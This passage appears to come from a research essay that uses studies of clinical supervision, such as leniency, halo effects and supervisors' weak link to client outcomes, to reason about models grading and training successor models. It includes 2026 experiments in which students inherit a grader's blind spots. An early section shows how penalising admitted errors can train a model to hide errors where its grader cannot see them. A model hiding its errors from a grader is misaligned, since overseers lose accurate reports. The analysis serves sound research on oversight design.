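These percentages can't be used to estimate how often models withhold information, because models may not share trainees' reasons for withholding it. However, a model could leave an error out of a summary of its work because it did not recognize the error, much as trainees leave out things that seem unimportant.

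Whether scoring that marks down admissions also encourages withholding depends on how often the grader finds hidden errors. Suppose a grader deducts a points when a successor admits an error, and a larger number, d, when the grader finds an error the successor didn't mention. If the grader finds such errors with probability p, hiding one costs p·d points on average. Training will favour hiding whenever

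p·d < a

Suppose a grader deducts two points for an admitted error and five for a hidden one it discovers. Hiding errors then scores better on average if the grader finds fewer than 40% of them. The grader will find the fewest in its own blind spots, so this scoring would reward hiding errors most where the grader most needs the information.

### Inadequate and harmful supervision

Sometimes trainees have good reason not to confide in a supervisor. Ellis and colleagues (2014), in *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, tried to define when supervision counts as a failure. Supervision is inadequate when the supervisor is unable or unwilling to improve the trainee's professional functioning, or falls below minimum standards. It is harmful when it injures the trainee emotionally or physically, for example when the supervisor threatens trainees, makes sexual overtures to them or pathologizes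 them by treating their ordinary difficulties as signs of mental disorder.

Ellis and colleagues wrote ten criteria for minimally adequate supervision and asked 34 experts to rate descriptions of what supervisors do. They used the ratings to list 16 descriptions of inadequate supervision and 21 of harmful supervision. They also distinguished "self-identified" bad supervision, which the trainee recognizes as bad, from "de facto" bad supervision, which meets the definition whatever the trainee thinks.

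Cook and Ellis (2021) later applied the framework to 310 people in supervision for a licence in 16 American jurisdictions. They classified 77.7% as currently receiving inadequate supervision and 30% as receiving harmful supervision. Many of these people had not recognized their supervision as inadequate or harmful. Inadequate supervision was less common among those who had a written contract with their supervisor.

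A long list of standards can easily produce a rate of inadequate supervision as high as nearly four in five. If supervisors had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, and missing one was enough to count as inadequate, 65% of them would be rated inadequate. The figure for harm also depends heavily on the definition. When Cook and Ellis tried a scoring rule that gave the supervisee more protection, the share in harmful supervision rose from 30% to 62.3%. So the studies show that substandard supervision is common by the experts' criteria, but not how many people it seriously hurts.

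The failure to recognize bad supervision might have a counterpart in today's methods of training models, though the emotional injury has no clear one. A successor that has learned to recognize good answers mainly from one grader's scores has little independent basis for judging that grader. Developers would therefore have to check the grader against outside criteria, as Ellis and colleagues did with supervisors.

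### Supervisors' scores and observers' scores

The most direct way to check a supervisor's grading is to have someone else score the same therapist. In *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers*, Martino, Ball and colleagues (2009) did this in community drug treatment programmes. The therapists were using motivational enhancement therapy, which tries to strengthen a client's own reasons for changing. Therapists, supervisors and independent observers all rated how far the therapists used the prescribed techniques (adherence) and how well they used them (competence).

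Therapists, supervisors and observers agreed reasonably well on whether the therapists had used several basic techniques. But both therapists and supervisors rated adherence and competence more favourably than the observers did. The supervisors' leniency is more concerning than the therapists', because supervision is supposed to correct for therapists' generous self-ratings.

A generous supervisor can still rank therapists correctly. Suppose observers give three therapists scores of 2, 3 and 4. A supervisor who gives them 4, 5 and 6 is two points too generous, but the scores correlate perfectly with the observers'. Another supervisor gives them 5, 3 and 4. These scores are only one point too generous on average, but the weakest therapist gets the highest one, and the correlation with the observers' scores is −0.5.

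Caron, Muggeo and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance between clinician, supervisor and observer ratings of therapeutic competence in CBT*, found that clinicians' and supervisors' ratings both correlated only weakly with observers' ratings. They randomly assigned 59 school-based clinicians to give anxious children either cognitive-behavioural therapy or the usual treatment. Clinicians rated their own confidence after 1,898 therapy sessions, supervisors rated competence after 613 supervision sessions, and observers rated it from 395 audio recordings.

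The ratings may have differed partly because the raters were judging different things. Clinicians rated confidence, while observers rated competence. Supervisors gave their scores after a supervision session, when many would have had only the clinician's account to go on. In the usual-treatment group, supervisors and clinicians agreed better when the supervisor had observed a session. This was not true in the cognitive-behavioural group, so access to the work can't fully explain the differences. Observers also make mistakes, and they can't learn from a recording of one session why the clinician chose to go slowly with a particular child.

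Having worked with a therapist before may also bias a supervisor's ratings. *Supervision for treatment of depression* (Simpson-Southward, Waller and Hardy, 2016) cites a study of treatment for cocaine dependence (Dennhag and colleagues, 2012) that attributed bias in supervisors' ratings to this prior relationship.

For models, the poor correlation that Caron and colleagues found would probably matter more in training, because constant generosity can cancel out there but a wrong ranking can't. The generosity that Martino and colleagues found would probably matter more in an audit. Developers could measure both by having independent graders score a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of scores. Supervisors may grade generously for human reasons, such as wanting to avoid an awkward conversation, but the comparison works whatever the cause.

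### Leniency and halo effects

Supervisors write a report on each trainee at the end of a placement, so universities have a lot of data on how supervisors grade. Gonsalvez and Freestone (2007) examined 12 years of these reports from clinical psychology training, covering 130 supervisors, 131 trainees and 291 placements. The researchers judged that leniency probably affected the ratings, and found that a trainee's rating in an earlier placement poorly predicted the next supervisor's rating.

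The reports covered 11 areas of performance, but the scores largely reflected one overall factor, which Gonsalvez and Freestone called clinical skills. This may be a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences the score for every separate skill. As a simple model, let the score for skill k be

s_k = t_k + h

where t_k is the trainee's true level on that skill and h is the supervisor's general impression. Suppose the true levels of different skills are unrelated to each other and to the impression. If h varies between trainees as much as each t_k does, any two scores will still correlate at 0.5.

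A single factor could also reflect real ability, because some trainees may be good at everything. If so, the next supervisor should usually notice it too, so the weak prediction from one placement to the next counts against this explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because placements differ, trainees improve, and if supervisors give nearly everyone high marks, there is little variation to predict.

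Gonsalvez and Crowe (2014) review the wider literature in *Evaluation of Psychology Practitioner Competence in Clinical Supervision* and conclude that leniency and halo effects systematically distort supervisors' ratings of broad areas of competence. They call this a paradox because nobody is better placed than the supervisor to judge a trainee's work. Bushnell, Gonsalvez and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing ourselves*, are more cautious. They call the data behind earlier criticisms "somewhat preliminary" and ask whether biased raters or defective rating forms are to blame.

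An experiment with a different form suggests that the usual rating form is at least partly responsible for leniency and halo effects. Gonsalvez, Bushnell and colleagues (2013) compiled 41 short descriptions of trainees at various stages of development in different areas of competence. Supervisors matched their trainees to these descriptions and also rated them on an ordinary scale. Matching reduced both problems in a pilot with a sample of 20 and a follow-up with 57. But lower and more varied scores are not necessarily more accurate, and researchers would need an independent measure of the trainees' skill to tell whether these were.

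A halo effect doesn't require a human motive, so a supervisor model that scores accuracy, clarity and safety separately could show one. Developers could test for it by adding one factual error to a well-written answer and changing nothing else. The accuracy score should fall and the other two should barely change. If all three fall together, or none does, the separate scores probably reflect a single general impression of the answer.

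### Does the therapist's gender change the advice?

Supervisors might also respond to features of a therapist that are unrelated to the quality of the work. Simpson-Southward and colleagues tested this with 89 supervisors of cognitive-behavioural therapy from eight European countries, nearly three quarters of them in the UK. Each supervisor read three short case descriptions, each about a therapist treating a depressed woman. One therapist was generally anxious, one was usually confident but anxious that day, and one was calm.

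The researchers randomly assigned supervisors to read about either three male therapists or three female ones. Apart from names and pronouns, the male and female versions were practically identical. After each vignette, supervisors rated from 1 to 5 how much they would focus on evidence-based techniques, on the alliance with the client and on other issues. The averages for techniques were:

| Therapist in the vignette | Female | Male |
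|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Generally anxious | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Anxious that day | 3.52 | 3.81 |

Supervisors focused less on techniques with the woman who was anxious that day than with either of the other two women. For the men, the differences were small and not statistically significant. From calm to anxious, the focus on techniques fell by 0.48 points for women and rose by 0.21 for men, a difference of 0.69 on a five-point scale. The combined effect of gender and anxiety was significant at p = 0.005 and would remain significant after correcting for tests of three areas of focus. Male and female supervisors showed the same pattern.

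Simpson-Southward and colleagues had expected supervisors to stress techniques more with men. Overall, supervisors didn't, and among calm therapists they stressed techniques more with women. A simple belief that men are more competent is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The researchers suggest that supervisors may see an anxious woman as more vulnerable, or as more likely to have noticed a real problem in the alliance, but the experiment didn't test either idea.

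The gender comparison is strong because of the random assignment and matched wording. The anxiety comparison is much weaker because the vignettes also differed in the client described and in the therapist's attitude to the treatment. Both anxious therapists were reluctant to push the client towards behavioural activation, a standard technique that gets depressed people to become active again, while the calm therapist was comfortable about starting it. Supervisors may have been responding to that reluctance or to something about the client. They did respond differently depending on the therapist's gender, but the experiment can't show that anxiety made gender matter.

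Simpson-Southward and colleagues also say that supervisors treated men the same regardless of anxiety, but this is true only of techniques. In the main analysis, supervisors focused more on the alliance when the therapist was anxious, with no sign that this differed by the therapist's gender. That effect was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the supervisors' age and gender, and only the combined effect of the therapist's anxiety and gender on techniques remained.

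Supervisors reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do with a nervous person in front of them. The researchers recruited them partly by word of mouth and don't know how many people saw the invitation, so the sample may not be typical. Still, the results show that supervisors' advice can depend on a detail that should be irrelevant, even when they have time to think and no relationship to protect.

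This design doesn't require the supervisor to have feelings, so it would be easy to adapt for a supervisor model. Developers could also avoid the problem with the anxiety comparison by writing one answer in both a hesitant and a confident tone, then labelling copies of each as the work of two different models. If the content is the same in all four versions, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the tone, the label or the combination of the two.

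## Clinic records and trials: does supervision help clients?

A supervisor's blind spots or generous marks matter to clients only to the extent that supervision affects how clients fare. Some researchers have searched clinics' records for signs that clients do better when their therapists have certain supervisors, and others have run trials that gave supervision to some therapists and not to others. In the largest sets of records, clients' results differ little from one supervisor to another. The trials suggest that supervision probably helps clients slightly, but there have been few trials and most are weak.

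### How much clients' results depend on the supervisor

Clinics that regularly give clients a questionnaire about their distress have a record of how much each client improved. Because clients are grouped by therapist and therapists by supervisor, which statisticians call nesting, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in outcomes is associated with the supervisor and how much with the therapist.

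Suppose supervisor A has two trainees, whose clients improve by 10 and 6 points on average, and supervisor B has two whose clients improve by 9 and 5. Trainees with the same supervisor differ by four points, but the supervisors' own averages, 8 and 7, differ by only one. In this clinic the trainee matters more than the supervisor. Real clients of the same trainee also vary a lot, so some of the difference between any two averages is luck. Researchers allow for this with a model such as

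y = μ + s + t + e

where y is a client's improvement, μ is the average for everyone, s is the supervisor's effect, t is the trainee's effect and e is everything else, including the client's circumstances and errors in the questionnaire. The supervisor's share of the variance is then

Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(t) + Var(e)]

Johns explains the same kind of figure for therapists in *A systematic review of therapist effects*. An effect of 5% means that differences between therapists account for 5% of the variance in clients' outcomes.

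Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) applied this method to the records of a non-profit mental health centre in Canada, with about 6,500 clients, 175 trainees and 23 supervisors. Supervisors explained less than 1% of the variance in client outcomes. O'Leary (2021) puts the figure at 0.04%, which was not statistically significant, in a review of 12 studies titled *Exploring the Relationship Between Clinical Supervision and Client Outcomes*. The trainees had plenty of supervision, with one hour of individual and two hours of group supervision every week.

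Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, repeated the analysis at a university counselling centre with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors. Supervisors again explained less than 1% of the variance in client outcomes. Rousmaniere co-wrote both studies, so the replication is not fully independent, but the clinic and clients were different.

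If clients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, their variance is also 1, and a 1% share gives supervisors a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. A supervisor one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of supervisors, and their clients would therefore end up about 0.1 standard deviations better off. If outcomes had a standard deviation of 20 points on the questionnaire, this would be two points, compared with an average improvement of 7.91 points among clients in Whipple and colleagues' study. If the share were 0.04%, the same supervisor's advantage would be less than half a point.

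Smaller studies had found larger effects. Callahan and colleagues (2009) studied 76 clients, 40 trainees and nine supervisors at an American training clinic. According to *Supervisors, Trainees, and Client Outcomes in the Training Clinic* (Rieck, 2014), supervisors in that study accounted for about 16% of the variance in clients' depression, even after the researchers adjusted for its initial severity and clients' ratings of their therapists. If so, clients of a supervisor one standard deviation above average would be 0.4 standard deviations better off, which is a large effect. O'Leary reports that the result was not statistically significant, though Rieck presents it as established.

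Luck can produce a large share in a sample this small. If supervisors make no difference at all, and a researcher simply sorts n clients by their k supervisors, the groups' averages will still differ a little. On average these differences will explain

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

of the variance. For nine supervisors and 76 clients, that is 8/75, or about 11%. For the 23 supervisors and 6,500 clients in Canada, it is about 0.3%. Some statistical methods correct for this. Without such a correction, most of a 16% share could be chance, and the much larger studies deserve more trust.

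Other small studies examined whether some kinds of supervisor did better than others. Wrape and colleagues (2015), with 310 clients and 23 supervisors, found that clients improved more when their therapist's supervisor had qualified more recently. It made no difference whether the supervisor belonged to the university's faculty. Rousmaniere and colleagues found that supervisors' experience and level of degree made little difference, so the advantage of newer supervisors may well have been due to chance.

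Supervisors' personality has been no better a guide to client outcomes. Rieck measured supervisors' emotional intelligence, personality and relationships with their trainees, and found that only openness to experience predicted meaningful differences in client outcomes. A 2015 article by Rieck and colleagues, which studied 13 supervisors, instead reported that clients did worse when their therapists' supervisors were more agreeable. O'Leary warns that the article tested many correlations, which makes false positives likely, and notes that one of its tables lists a variable's correlation with itself as −0.39, when it should always be 1.

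Results can also depend on who rates the outcome. Dodenhoff (1981) studied 12 supervisors and 59 counselling students. Supervisors with a more direct style rated the students' clients as having done better, but the clients' own ratings showed no such link. Steinhelber and colleagues (1984) found that the number of times a trainee discussed a client in supervision did not predict how that client did. Clients did better, by the trainees' own ratings, when the trainee and supervisor favoured the same school of therapy. But a trainee who agrees with the supervisor about how therapy works may simply be more confident that it is working.

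Dodenhoff's result has a counterpart for models. If a supervisor model coaches a successor and then rates the successor's improvement, the rating may partly reflect how closely the successor followed the supervisor's advice.

The best evidence that a supervisor's conduct matters comes from multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment with unusually tight rules for young people with serious antisocial behaviour. Schoenwald and colleagues (2009) used data on 1,979 families, 429 therapists and 122 supervisors. Caregivers reported more improvement in the young people when supervisors followed the programme's supervision protocol more closely. The researchers did not assign supervisors to follow it more or less closely, so a well-run clinic might have produced both the better supervision and the better results. Still, the sample was large, and supervisors are easier to compare when they all work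 from one protocol.

### Why small differences don't make supervision useless

Every trainee in the two large studies had a supervisor, so the studies can't show how clients would have done without supervision. Supervisors would explain none of the variance in clients' results if supervision did nothing, but also if every supervisor improved those results by exactly five points. O'Leary makes the same point about Rousmaniere and colleagues' finding that clients did about equally well under different supervisors.

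The clinic studies could also have missed real differences between supervisors. A manager might give the weakest trainees to the best supervisor, and those trainees' clients would then do only as well as everyone else's. In Canada, therapy lasted an average of only 4.81 sessions, which left supervisors little time to affect any one client. Questionnaires are also imprecise. If half the variance in outcomes is measurement error, differences between supervisors that explain 1% of the total variance explain 2% of the real variance between clients, which raises the advantage of a better supervisor from 0.1 standard deviations to about 0.14.

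The true differences could be somewhat larger for these reasons, but only a lot of hidden matching could conceal an effect as large as the one Callahan and colleagues found. In a clinic like these two, replacing an average supervisor with a good one probably wouldn't help clients much.

AI developers could easily misread a comparison of graders in the same way. If a company trains four copies of a successor, each with a different grader, and the copies turn out equally good, the choice among those graders doesn't matter much. But the company still can't tell whether grading had any effect. To find out, it would need to train a fifth copy without a grader.

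### Trials with and without supervision

Watkins (2011) reviewed 30 years of research and found 18 studies of supervision and client outcome. Several did not measure client outcome, although they had been labelled as outcome research, and Watkins considered only three interpretable. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider search, which found 32 studies that measured therapists or clients before and after supervision. Only 16 were randomized trials, and many of those compared two forms of supervision.

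The best-known trial that included unsupervised therapists is by Bambling and colleagues (2006) in Australia. It involved 127 therapists, 127 clients with major depression and 40 supervisors. All the clients were offered eight sessions of problem-solving treatment. One group of therapists had supervision in skills for building an alliance with the client, another had supervision about how the relationship was developing, and the third had none.

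Clients whose therapists had supervision reported significantly less depression at the end of treatment. They also rated the alliance higher and were more satisfied. According to O'Leary, 30.6% of clients in the unsupervised group didn't complete treatment, compared with 6.2% in the supervised groups. The two kinds of supervision did about equally well.

The large difference in dropout makes the depression scores harder to interpret. If people left the unsupervised group because they were getting worse, those who stayed would make the group look better than it was, and the study would understate the benefit of supervision. If people left because they already felt well, the study would overstate the benefit.

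The trial also can't show why supervision helped. Therapists in the supervised groups had a supervision session before treatment began, and O'Leary notes that the researchers did not control for its influence. Nobody was blind to who had supervision, and the therapists may have put more effort into a method they believed in. Knowing they would have to discuss the client with someone could also have made them more careful. How closely therapists followed the treatment did not correlate with clients' improvement, so the benefit probably didn't come from supervisors keeping them to the manual. Bambling and colleagues themselves suggested that something common to both kinds of supervision may have helped.

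The finding that the two kinds of supervision were equally good is weak. If the 127 clients were divided evenly among three groups, each group had about 42. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. That would be a lot to expect from a change in the supervisor's focus.

Another limitation, which Rieck points out, is that the therapists had an average of 8.8 years' experience, so they were not beginners, who are supposed to need supervision most. Trainees are usually required to have supervision, so it is hard to find a group of them who can go without it. Supervision might help beginners more because they have more to learn, or less because they can't yet put the advice into practice.

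Bradshaw and colleagues (2007) studied 23 British mental health nurses who were learning to give psychological help to people with schizophrenia. Some nurses had supervision at work in addition to their course's group supervision. Their clients' symptoms improved more overall than those of clients seen by nurses from earlier courses, but their clients did not improve more in social functioning or in negative symptoms such as withdrawal. The nurses supervised at work were also older and more experienced, which alone could explain the difference.

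In another trial, supervision may have affected the comparison group too. Andersson and colleagues randomly chose which clients a therapist would discuss in supervision, rather than which therapists would receive it. The clients discussed did no better than the others, and if anything slightly worse. But the researchers acknowledged that therapists could have applied what they learned from discussing one client to the rest. A developer who lets a supervisor model grade a successor's answers on only some subjects would face the same problem, because training on one subject can change how a model answers on another. Using separate copies of the successor, one with supervision and one without, would avoid this.

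### Giving trainees and supervisors the clients' scores

Supervisors mostly depend on what trainees tell them, so showing them how clients say they are doing could improve supervision. Reese and colleagues (2009) tried this with 28 trainees, nine supervisors and about 100 clients at several American clinics. One group of trainees received feedback from their clients every week and discussed it in supervision, while the others had ordinary supervision. The clients of trainees who received feedback improved more, with a small to medium effect.

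The article reports random assignment without explaining how the researchers did it. Trainees and supervisors both saw the feedback, and the trainees might have used it just as well without discussing it with anyone. Testing this would require a group of trainees who received the scores but didn't take them to supervision. Clients in the feedback group also averaged more sessions (5.4 compared with 4.19), which could account for some of the improvement. That wouldn't necessarily count against feedback, since the feedback may have been why clients stayed longer.

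Trainees' confidence in their counselling was moderately correlated with their clients' results in the feedback group, and hardly at all in the other group. Perhaps trainees learned from their regular scores how well they were doing, but with so few trainees in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Trainees' satisfaction with supervision and their alliance with the supervisor had little to do with how clients did in either group. A clinic that judges its supervisors by asking trainees how much they like them may therefore learn little about how clients are doing.

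Feedback doesn't always change what therapists do. Dorsey and colleagues also tested supervision in which the supervisor monitored clients' symptoms and how faithfully the therapist delivered the treatment. Schreyer and colleagues report that this supervision did not significantly improve therapists' adherence compared with ordinary supervision in an earlier phase of the study. Adding rehearsal of techniques made no significant difference either.

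If researchers measure success with the same scores that trainees see, trainees may learn to raise the scores without helping the client, for example by ending each session on a cheerful note just before the client fills in the form. This risk is much greater for models, so a company can't use user ratings from training as proof that users are better off.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

Schreyer and colleagues could include 13 of their 32 studies in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. For symptoms, a negative g means that clients did better with the supervision being tested.

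| Outcome | Comparisons | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' symptoms | 9 | −0.24 | −0.48 to 0.00 |
| Therapists' competence | 7 | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 |
| Alliance with the client | 8 | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 |

None of the three effects is statistically significant, but all three favour supervision, and the interval for symptoms only just reaches zero. If symptoms follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means about 59% of clients in the supervision group had fewer symptoms than the average client in the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Bambling and colleagues had 127 clients in total, but a trial would need about 270 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and more if clients shared therapists.

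The journal published a *Correction* in January 2026 that fixes one reference and adds a missing author's name. The results did not change.

These averages depend heavily on the comparison group. When the comparison was passive, such as no supervision, supervision had large and significant effects on competence (0.95, 0.14 to 1.76) and alliance (1.12, 0.21 to 2.03). When the comparison was another active form of supervision, the effects were 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) on competence and 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) on alliance. We would expect this pattern if supervision helps but one kind is about as good as another.

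However, each of these numbers is based on only three or four comparisons, and the difference between the two types of comparison was not itself statistically significant for either outcome. The active comparisons also tended to differ in technical details, such as whether the supervisor gave feedback during the session or afterwards from a video. Trials have hardly tested whether very different approaches to supervision produce different results.

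For symptoms, the effect was −0.28 against passive comparisons and −0.11 against active ones. The article appears to have swapped their intervals, because each interval is centred on the other estimate. Swapping them back gives −0.62 to 0.07 for passive comparisons and −0.54 to 0.33 for active ones. Both intervals include zero, so the likely mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

The interval for the main effect on symptoms may also be slightly too narrow, which matters since it already ends exactly at zero. The nine comparisons came from seven trials, because Bambling and colleagues and one other team each compared two supervised groups with the same unsupervised group. If the clients in that unsupervised group happened to do badly, both comparisons would make supervision look better. The analysis of symptoms seems to have treated the two comparisons as independent.

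Short supervision may have lowered some of the average effects. When Schreyer and colleagues left out trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the effect on competence rose to 0.74 and became significant (0.20 to 1.29). The effect on alliance rose to 0.92. Schreyer and colleagues describe this as significant too in their discussion, but the interval includes zero (−0.03 to 1.87). The estimate for symptoms stayed the same because every trial that measured them had at least three supervision sessions.

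Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest grade on the standard scale, for all three outcomes. Only three of the 16 randomized studies had a low risk of bias. There were also too few studies to check whether trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make supervision look more effective than it is.

Schreyer and colleagues suggest that the benefits of supervision may level off once it meets certain basic conditions, though nobody has established what those conditions are. This would fit the clinic records well. If most supervisors at a decent clinic meet the conditions, their trainees' clients will do about equally well, and may still do better than they would have without supervision. The guess is reasonable, but no study has compared similar trainees with no supervisor, a poor one and a good one.

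### Should client outcome be the test?

Many researchers, as mentioned earlier, treat client outcome as the acid test of supervision. Milne disputes this in *Beyond the “Acid Test”*.

Milne argues that supervision has several purposes. Some researchers say it exists to change the therapist. A trainee who learns to handle panic attacks this year may help clients for the next 30 years, and very little of that shows up in the results of the client they were discussing at the time. Milne also puts safety before effectiveness. Between 5% and 10% of clients in clinical trials get worse, and a supervisor who prevents some of this does valuable work even if the average client does no better.

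Another argument is that client outcomes alone don't explain why supervision succeeded or failed. In a randomized trial by White and Winstanley (2010), supervision of psychiatric nurses had no significant effect on quality of care or client satisfaction. But the nurses met in groups of six for 45 to 60 minutes a month, at most ten minutes per nurse, and management problems may have interfered. The trial therefore doesn't show that good supervision is ineffective.

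Milne would therefore check each step by which supervision is meant to help the client. Researchers would first make sure that the supervisors had been properly trained and were supervising as intended. They would then measure whether the trainee learned something from supervision and used it in therapy, and finally whether the client benefited. Milne still wants evidence about clients, but objects to treating it as the only result that counts before anyone knows whether the earlier steps have worked.

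A trainee's improvement may not benefit the client. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues that found no relationship between client outcomes and either therapists' competence or their adherence to the treatment. A smaller meta-analysis by Zarafonitis and colleagues found a small correlation between competence and outcomes, and none for adherence.

A rough calculation shows how much can get lost on the way. Suppose supervision raises competence by 0.47 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis, and each standard deviation of competence improves client outcomes by 0.1. Clients would then gain

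0.47 × 0.1 = 0.047

standard deviations, or about a fifth of the 0.24 that the meta-analysis found for symptoms. If the 0.24 is real, supervision must help clients mostly in some other way, perhaps by strengthening the alliance or keeping them in therapy. Or the measures of competence may miss what makes therapists effective, which is plausible given how poorly different raters agree about it.

Some family therapists want supervisors to be accountable for clients' results in every case. AAMFT's *Outcomes Framework for Supervision*, an article from the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, proposes that supervisor and therapist agree on measurable targets and review them at each meeting. In its example, the targets for a 16-year-old with anorexia and a violent home were a 10% rise in both her weight and her number of visits home without an incident within four weeks. She met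 both. The article presents her weight gain as a sign that the therapy and the supervision were working. But social workers had also moved her to a refuge and a paediatrician was monitoring her, so nobody can tell what the supervisor contributed. Tracking her weight was still a good idea, because it would have shown quickly if the plan was failing.

Milne's steps help identify where supervision fails, but measuring them can't replace measuring client outcomes. A clinic that measured only its trainees' competence could spend years improving it with almost no benefit to clients.

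Developers who compare copies of a successor trained with different graders should therefore also test them without involving any of the graders. If a copy scores better with its own grader but does no better on these tests than a copy trained without a grader, it has learned what its grader rewards, with no benefit to users.

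## Experiments on what a trained model takes from its grader or teacher

Guest could not rerun the trainees' year with different supervisors, but AI researchers can do the equivalent by training copies of one model with different graders, and several teams did so in 2026. In some experiments, the model being trained, called the student, received only scores for its own answers. In others, it trained on text written by another model, called the teacher.

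### How a reward changes the answers it scores

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, so that chasing the reward doesn't damage its other abilities. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model, p is the trained model and b is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are the same and grows as they separate.

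At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. For that to hold, r − b · log(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer, which gives

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

The ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/b), and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose b is 0.2 and the model starts out equally likely to answer a question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. If the grader accepts the answer, the multipliers are exp(5), about 148, for answering and exp(2.5), about 12, for "I don't know", so the trained model answers about 92% of the time. If the grader rejects the answer, the multiplier for answering is 1, and the trained model answers about 8% of the time.

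Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels in the rescaling. This agrees with the earlier point that uniform leniency does no harm in training. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so a reward can only select among answers the model already gives. The starting odds also matter a lot. For example, a model that begins by answering 99% of the time would still answer 89% of the time after a rejection.

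The formula covers only the questions used in training. Because the same weights produce the model's answers to all other questions, training will change some of those answers too, but only experiments can show which ones.

### What graders teach about single answers

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs, using the rewards and penalty weight from the example above. The students were two open models, Llama with 8 billion weights and Qwen with 7 billion. Each run trained one student on 750 short factual questions, which it could answer or decline with "I don't know", and then tested it on about 750 new ones.

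These runs don't follow the formula exactly. The training method divides each score's distance from its group's average by the spread of scores in that group. In a group split evenly between rejected answers and "I don't know", the gap between the two becomes 2 instead of 0.5, so a verdict has a much stronger effect on training than in the example. Yue and Vance also tried to explain the differences between judges with a simple rule based on expected reward, but it failed.

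The graders included an answer key, five open judges about the same size as the students, another judge that was given the correct answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. The researchers also built graders with errors they had placed by hand.

Lenient judges rewarded many wrong answers, and the students learned those answers, but almost only for the questions they were trained on. A judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, and 3 points more often on new questions. A grader that accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule gave the same result. It accepted about 84% of its student's wrong answers on training questions and about 35% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

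More surprisingly, students also learned little from correct verdicts about when to trust their own answers. Yue and Vance compared the trained students with a baseline in which the untrained student sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least, abstaining as often overall as the trained students did. On a scale from 0 to 100, students graded with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, students graded by Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and students graded by the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above it. The last two differences could be chance. Question by question, the graders' knowledge produced about one corrected answer in a hundred.

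The student could now do in one attempt what had previously taken 32 samples. But it mostly learned to use its own uncertainty, which any reasonable grader could have taught it.

The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, students gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. One judge got Llama to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and Llama then correctly answered about a third of those it had previously got wrong. A student can apply a habit like this to any question, but learning the right answer to one question helps only with that question.

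### How a blind spot spreads

Before training, Llama gave Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with a strict judge, it answered "I don't know". It did the same for Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but still answered for Kazakhstan and the United States. In total, it declined to answer 98% of the 187 questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before training. None of those questions had appeared in training.

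Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

The judge was not ignorant of these capitals. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers it scored above about 98%. The researchers had made it strict because lenient judges taught students to answer everything. A very strict grader has to reject some correct answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the grader accepts only a share A of all answers, it must reject at least

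1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were right and the judge accepted about 37% of all its answers, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right ones, whatever it knew. The blind spot lay in which ones it rejected.

To show that the 12 verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its rejections and edited the list by hand. They used a more lenient setting, where the judge had accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the capitals in the test when none of the 12 former-state answers were on the list, and 90% when all 12 were. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

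They also tried intermediate numbers with a stricter list, copied from another judge:

| Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | Capitals Llama refused | Capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections had refusal rates of 9% and 54%, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The overall pattern is hard to dismiss, because the lists differed in at most 12 of 750 questions.

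This is close to the test that the first section proposed for inherited blind spots, and here the student did inherit one.

The students were often stricter than their judges about former states. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. Its students refused 89% and 5%, which came close to a rule of refusing former states and answering present-day ones. At a more lenient setting, however, the same judge rejected 44% of the correct former-state answers and its Llama students refused only 7%. Qwen usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

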